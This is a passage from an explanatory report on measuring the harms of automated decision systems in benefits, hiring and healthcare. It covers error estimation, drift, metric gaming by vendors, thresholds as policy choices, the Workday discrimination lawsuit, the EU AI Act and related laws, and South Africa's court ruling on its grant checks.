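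The agency can narrow this range by re-examining a random 60 of the 240 cases without an appeal. If 12 of those refusals were wrong, probably about 48 of the 240 were. Adding the 30 successful appeals gives about 78 wrongful refusals, or 26%. The agency should also record how long appeals take, since winning after six months is little use to someone who needed the money for rent. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a memo on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, adds that individual complaints are a poor way to detect discrimination, which may be visible only across many cases.

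Some people may not apply because they have heard about the checks. Error counts don't include them, so the agency has to estimate their number from changes in applications. Suppose applications fall from 10,000 to 9,600 in districts that use the system, and from 10,000 to 9,900 in similar districts that don't. The system may have deterred about 300 people. Some of them may have planned to cheat, so the agency needs a survey, or another department's records of who qualifies, to estimate how many were eligible.

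*Drift* is a change in the applicants, the data or the meaning of the outcome that makes a model less suitable over time. Some drift is easy to notice. If the base rate of errors halved to 3.5%, Y's precision would drop from 47% to about 30%, and caseworkers would soon complain. But if a new tax rule caused 300 errors of a kind absent from the model's training data, and the model flagged none of them, recall would fall from 60% to 42% while the number of flags and the precision stayed the same. Only continued random checks of unflagged applications would reveal this.

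Monitoring systems in use is probably the least developed stage of evaluation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical systems, found many papers that call for clear ownership, feedback channels and plans for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do these things. One practical safeguard is to approve a system for a fixed period, such as two years, and renew the approval only if someone shows that the system still works.

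### Which harms already have measures?

An agency will find many ready-made measures of gaps between groups but few of the burdens described above. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers. Of these, 367 concern fairness, 167 transparency, 112 privacy and 84 trust. Only 79 concern seven other principles, including dignity, responsibility and autonomy. The table sorts the same 791 measures by the harm they relate to.

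| Type of harm | Measures | What they mainly cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to relations between people, including loss of privacy or control | 231 | Privacy leaks, influence on users, well-being | Violence that technology makes easier |
| Harm to society | 205 | Whether people understand the system; energy use | Cultural, economic and political harm |
| Loss of money or opportunity | 198 | Differences between groups in outcomes and errors | Mostly, how people deal with the decision (7% of measures) |
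| Stereotyping and under-representation | 104 | Patterns in data, models and outputs | How people interact with the system |
| Worse service for some groups | 53 | Differences in performance | Nearly all direct experience of the service |

Wrongly stopping someone's benefit causes a financial loss, a type of harm that has many measures. But 84% of these measures assess the model, which is the same whether a wrongful flag stops someone's payments for three days or six weeks. Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting them, and no papers considered long-term monitoring except a few that tracked energy use.

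The review's searches covered computing research and mostly ended in August 2023, so it may have missed newer measures and work in fields such as public administration. Its counts also depend on the researchers' judgement about which harm each measure relates to. They are better evidence of what computer scientists have studied than of what can be measured.

### One score or several?

Officials given a dozen figures for each system may want a single score. The best reason to combine the figures is that a useless system can do well on any one of them. *mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models' medical advice changes when only the patient's race or sex does. A model that recommends emergency care for everyone looks perfectly fair because it treats all groups identically, but it doesn't help a nurse decide whom to see first. The paper therefore combines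 fairness and accuracy into a score that is high only when both are. Designers of a combined score must also state how much weight they give each measure, whereas officials weighing separate figures do so without saying how.

A combined score can hide a serious failure. If one system scores 95 for accuracy, 95 for speed and 20 for its appeals process, its average is 70, the same as a system that scores 70 on all three. Yet people whom the first system wrongly refuses have almost no way to correct the mistake. How each part is scored can matter too. The mFARM method gives a model full marks on a component of fairness if a statistical test finds no significant difference between groups, so testing fewer cases can raise the score.

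Net benefit avoids some of these problems because it combines only the benefit of correct flags and the harm of wrongful ones, and its weight has a plain meaning. An agency can first exclude any system that breaks a fixed limit on something it isn't willing to trade, such as a two-week maximum for wrongful suspensions, and then use net benefit to choose among the rest.

### What happens when measures become targets?

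Once managers or vendors are rewarded for a figure, they have a reason to improve it without improving the system.

| Target | How to meet it without improving decisions | Figure that would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | Flag only the most obvious cases | Errors found in random checks of unflagged cases |
| Few successful appeals | Make appealing slow or difficult | Errors found in refusals that nobody appealed |
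| Short average wait | Settle easy cases first and leave hard ones | Longest waits |
| Few overrides | Discourage staff from disagreeing with the model | Second review of accepted flags |
| High net benefit | Choose w after seeing the results | Net benefit over a range fixed in advance |

For example, a vendor could raise the threshold until the model flags only 100 applications, 90 of them correctly. Its precision would be 90%, but it would find only 13% of the errors. Similarly, the vendor of model X would prefer a w of 0.05, and the vendor of model Y a w of 0.20. An agency can prevent this by publishing its measures, weights and limits before it asks for bids.

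Figures from random checks are the hardest of these to manipulate, as long as someone outside the project draws the sample and examines the cases. They also cost the most, because experienced staff must spend hours reviewing files, most of which are in order.

### What can a small organisation afford?

A small organisation has few cases on which to test a model, as well as little money for testing. Suppose a charity receives 200 applications a year and 14 contain errors. If a model finds eight of them, its estimated recall is 57%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 82%. A larger budget wouldn't narrow that range, because the charity has no more cases to test.

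Ten such charities that use the same model could pool their records. With 80 of 140 errors found, the range narrows to between 49% and 65%. The charities would need to record errors the same way, and the combined figure could still hide a problem at one of them. A vendor could also pay for a silent trial at each customer, which would at least catch a fault like the change of image format.

Other measures cost little, whatever the charity's size. The charity can record the date of every flag and every final decision, note each override with a reason, and have a trustee read 20 randomly chosen refusals a month. *AI as an intervention* points out that randomised trials are expensive and recommends making good use of silent trials and past data first. If a charity can't manage even a silent trial or a test on past data, it has no way of knowing whether the model helps, and a short published rule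 that staff and applicants can check is safer than a model.

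## Who decides which losses are acceptable, and what does the law require?

An evaluation can estimate how many people a system will wrongly flag, but someone still has to decide how many are too many. Often an engineer makes that decision without thinking of it as one.

### A threshold is a policy

Every threshold implies a weight for wrongful flags relative to correct ones. The benefit agency from the first section flags scores above 0.35, so if its scores are calibrated, it treats a needless check as 0.54 times as bad as catching an error is good (0.35/0.65). At a threshold of 0.10, the weight would be 0.11. Whoever enters the threshold in the software sets this weight, even if no official has ever discussed it.

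The choice of fairness measure sets policy in the same way. DWP, Britain's welfare department, is testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Suppose 10,000 reviews picked at random would find 2,000 errors, and 1,600 of the 8,000 needless reviews would fall on disabled claimants. Suppose also that 10,000 reviews picked by the model would find 3,000 errors, but 2,400 of the 7,000 needless reviews would fall on disabled claimants. The model would be more precise but worse for disabled people who have made no mistake. Statistics can't settle whether finding 1,000 more errors is worth 800 more needless reviews of disabled claimants.

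| Who chooses | What they often settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Target and default threshold | Epic recommends 25 as a starting threshold for its sepsis model |
| Data team | Training weights and which groups to test | Amsterdam's bias tests left out parents |
| Officials | Purpose and fairness measure | Amsterdam equalised the false positive share |
| Legislators and ministers | Who qualifies and which tests are compulsory | South Africa's 2022 regulations made applications for a grant online-only |
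| Courts | Whether the result was lawful, often years later | A South African judge struck down parts of those regulations in 2025 |

Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, warn that without formal policies, choices about which losses to accept depend on individual developers' preferences and how well they understand the effects on other people. Elected politicians have a better claim to decide how to weigh one loss against another, but they can't approve every threshold. They could set limits, such as the longest time an agency may hold back someone's money, and require officials to publish the choices they make within those limits.

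### Ranking, weighing or accepting the conflict

Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, imagines a sentencing tool that predicts reoffending more accurately than judges do. Its maker keeps the inputs and their weights secret, and would not sell the tool if required to publish them. Courts must give up either accuracy or transparency. They could refuse any tool that poses such a conflict, but Petersen points out that this would probably mean never using AI.

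Courts could rank the principles. Under a strict ranking, the higher principle takes priority even when little is at stake for it, so a court that puts transparency first must reject the tool even if it would prevent hundreds of mistakes. Sanderson and colleagues describe a cruder version in which an organisation follows whichever principle seems dominant, sometimes because the others cost more to implement.

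A team can also reduce all the principles to one value, such as well-being, or to one weighted score. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for explainability, and model B scores 0.8 and 0.7. With equal weights, B wins by 0.75 to 0.65. If accuracy counts for 80%, A wins by 0.80 to 0.78. A wins whenever accuracy counts for more than 75%, so a team that already prefers A only has to choose a weight above that.

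Petersen prefers to accept that some conflicts have no neutral solution, and grants that ranking values or using a single value would resolve them better in theory, but not in real decisions. This position seems right for most public agencies, since people who disagree about a system will usually disagree about the ranking or the weights too. Some choices are still plainly bad, because a system below the Pareto frontier could do better on one measure without doing worse on another. Someone with the authority to choose has to pick among the options on the frontier and defend the choice.

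### What a justification should contain

Sanderson and colleagues apply a checklist from medical ethics to AI. It sets six conditions for overriding one principle in favour of another. The table applies these conditions to the earlier example of an agency that checks declared rents above £900 and wants to keep that limit secret.

| Condition | What the agency would have to show |
|---|---|
| The reasons for one principle are stronger | False rent claims do more harm than secrecy does to honest applicants |
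| The override has a realistic chance of working | People who know the limit really do declare less |
| No alternative is morally better | Checking tenancy agreements would not work as well |
| The infringement is as small as possible | It withholds only the limit, and applicants can see and correct their own data |
| The bad effects are as small as possible | Honest applicants get an answer within days |
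| Those affected get impartial treatment | Secrecy does not make errors harder to correct for some groups than for others |

The agency would probably fail the third condition, since it could check tenancy agreements instead. But developers judge for themselves whether they have met the conditions, and they can reach opposite answers in good faith. One team may aim for the greatest total benefit and another for the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

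The record should therefore name the person who decided and state how many people in each group the agency expects to lose out. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also have it state who chose the system's objective, which alternatives were considered, and what would happen without automation. A date for reconsidering the decision would also help, since the numbers will change.

### When the buyer can't look inside

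An agency that buys a closed system still has to answer for the decisions it makes with that system, but it can't choose a different target, retrain the model, or search for an equally accurate version with smaller gaps between groups. The Ontario college discussed earlier could adjust only the outputs, and most of those adjustments did little or moved errors from one group to another.

South Wales Police used facial recognition software whose maker treated its training data as a trade secret. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality, because neither the force nor anyone independent had checked the software for bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

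Buyers should secure access before signing a contract. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend contracts that guarantee documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing, and that let the buyer leave without losing essential data. A small charity may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, but a national agency usually has enough.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit will test how much responsibility the vendor bears. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match, for example as "strong" or "low". Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than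 100 jobs at companies using Workday and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

His record alone can't prove discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. An applicant with those odds each time would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. Among millions of applicants, that would happen to many people, and it would be more likely for weaker candidates.

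The claim the judge has allowed alleges *disparate impact*, which means that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever anyone intended. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what plaintiffs must show: a significant disparity, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between them. The order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim.

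Workday replies that its customers make the decisions. The judge, Rita Lin, has so far held that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could make Workday liable, because software that recommends some candidates and rejects others participates in the decision. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in June 2026 she applied a California precedent under which a vendor is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes a lawyer who says employers also remain liable for their vendors' mistakes.

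The plaintiffs suing Workday have found it harder to get evidence than to make their allegation. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential, because its attorneys had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of those data. Yet some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

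In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that there is no evidence its features scored most of them. Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Workday also argued that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence, because most applications fail at any employer. A useful comparison would need the rejection rate by age at both kinds of employer. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

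### What does the law require someone to measure?

The EU's AI Act (2024) has the most detailed requirements. It classes systems for hiring, education and access to public benefits as high-risk, and it puts most duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

- Article 9 (risk management) requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable.
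- Article 10 (data) requires sufficiently representative data, checks for bias, and an account of what the data are supposed to measure. It also permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.
- Article 15 (accuracy) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. It sets no minimum.
- Article 27 (fundamental rights) requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to assess the effects on people's rights before first use. They must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system, and how people can complain.

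Article 10 would have required the developer of the US hospital algorithm to document that it used cost as a proxy for health need, and somebody might then have objected. But for most of these uses, the provider certifies its own system, so the organisation selling it also decides which risks are acceptable. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages agencies to involve affected groups only "where appropriate".

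These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower but already in force. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace a hiring decision must have had the tool independently audited within the past year. The employer must also publish the impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined, but the law sets no pass mark. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

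Few employers seem to have published an audit or a notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 with a published audit and 13 with the required notice to applicants. The others have not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and outsiders can't tell which employers decided wrongly. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's review of 32 companies had found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

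Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and users to assess the impact of their systems every year. Legislators delayed it until June 2026, but in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones, and offer correction of data and human review, but they will not have to carry out impact assessments. In Connecticut, according to Mills, a law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

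In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the theory, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that New York and New Jersey have recently made their own rules.

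In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality but doesn't prescribe a metric, so DWP judges its own results. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that an internal assessment of the department's Advances model found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said these raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision. That response doesn't address the harm of the check itself, which delays a payment even when the employee finds nothing wrong. The model for selecting reviews raises the same issue, and DWP would again be judging a system it wants to use.

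| Law | What someone must measure or record | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, bias in the data, risks to rights | Poor results that the provider calls acceptable, and harm from simple automated rules |
| New York City | Impact ratios by race and sex | Age and disability, and whether the tool picks good workers |
| Colorado, from 2027 | No measure of disparity | A pattern visible only across many people's cases |
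| US disparate impact law | A disparity and its cause, if someone sues | Harm for which plaintiffs can't get the data |
| UK equality duty | Enough to show "due regard" | Unequal errors that officials considered and accepted |

### What South Africa's ruling adds

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with little or no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the result of automated checks final. These checked applicants against government databases and looked for money in their bank accounts. May's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026) reports that the government contracts commercial banks to verify applicants' income.

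A bank can report a deposit accurately, but the deposit may not be income, because the money may be a loan or belong to somebody else. Using deposits as a proxy for income can therefore cause errors even without machine learning. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules people wrote, so a rule-based income check that uses deposits would probably fall outside it.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The regulations also changed who qualified, so the drop doesn't measure wrongful refusals. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the campaigners who sued put the wrongful exclusion rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. If appeals only repeat the same bank check, they will nearly always give the same result, even when the first decision was wrong, so a department could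 not use the 99% figure as proof that its decisions were right.

In January 2025 the High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with the cost of living, and increase the grant over time. The government appealed. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while judges asked whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The appeal court heard the case in August. As of 25 November it had not ruled, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

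The Treasury's objection is serious, because judges don't have to balance a national budget. But wrongly refusing a million eligible people, at R370 a month each, also saves about R4.4 billion a year. If the government judged the checks by their effect on spending, it would count these wrongful refusals as a success.

### Do binding tests reward paperwork?

One argument for binding tests is that, without enforcement, following ethical principles can conflict with a company's commercial priorities, as Sanderson and colleagues point out. Organisations that test voluntarily are also likely to be the more careful ones. A court can also order a remedy that nobody would have identified from the metrics. People without a phone never appeared in the South African system's data, so improving its accuracy on recorded cases would not have helped them.

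The case against such requirements is that organisations learn to meet them with paperwork. Employers in New York can comply by publishing a ratio, however low, or avoid the duty by deciding that their tool isn't covered. Lawsuits can also make testing more secretive. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under lawyers' direction so that the results stay privileged. Workday said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, and the magistrate judge held that this did not oblige it to reveal the results.

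This objection is much stronger against a duty to write an assessment than against a duty to let outsiders check results. Suppose a law required an independent body to re-examine 500 randomly chosen refusals a year, using bank statements and interviews, and to suspend any system if more than 5% of those refusals were wrong. If the campaigners' 33% is right, about 165 of the 500 South African refusals would have been wrong. The limit would have been 25, and the government could not have passed by writing a better report. Such a test would still miss people who never managed to apply, and legislators would have to justify the 5% limit.
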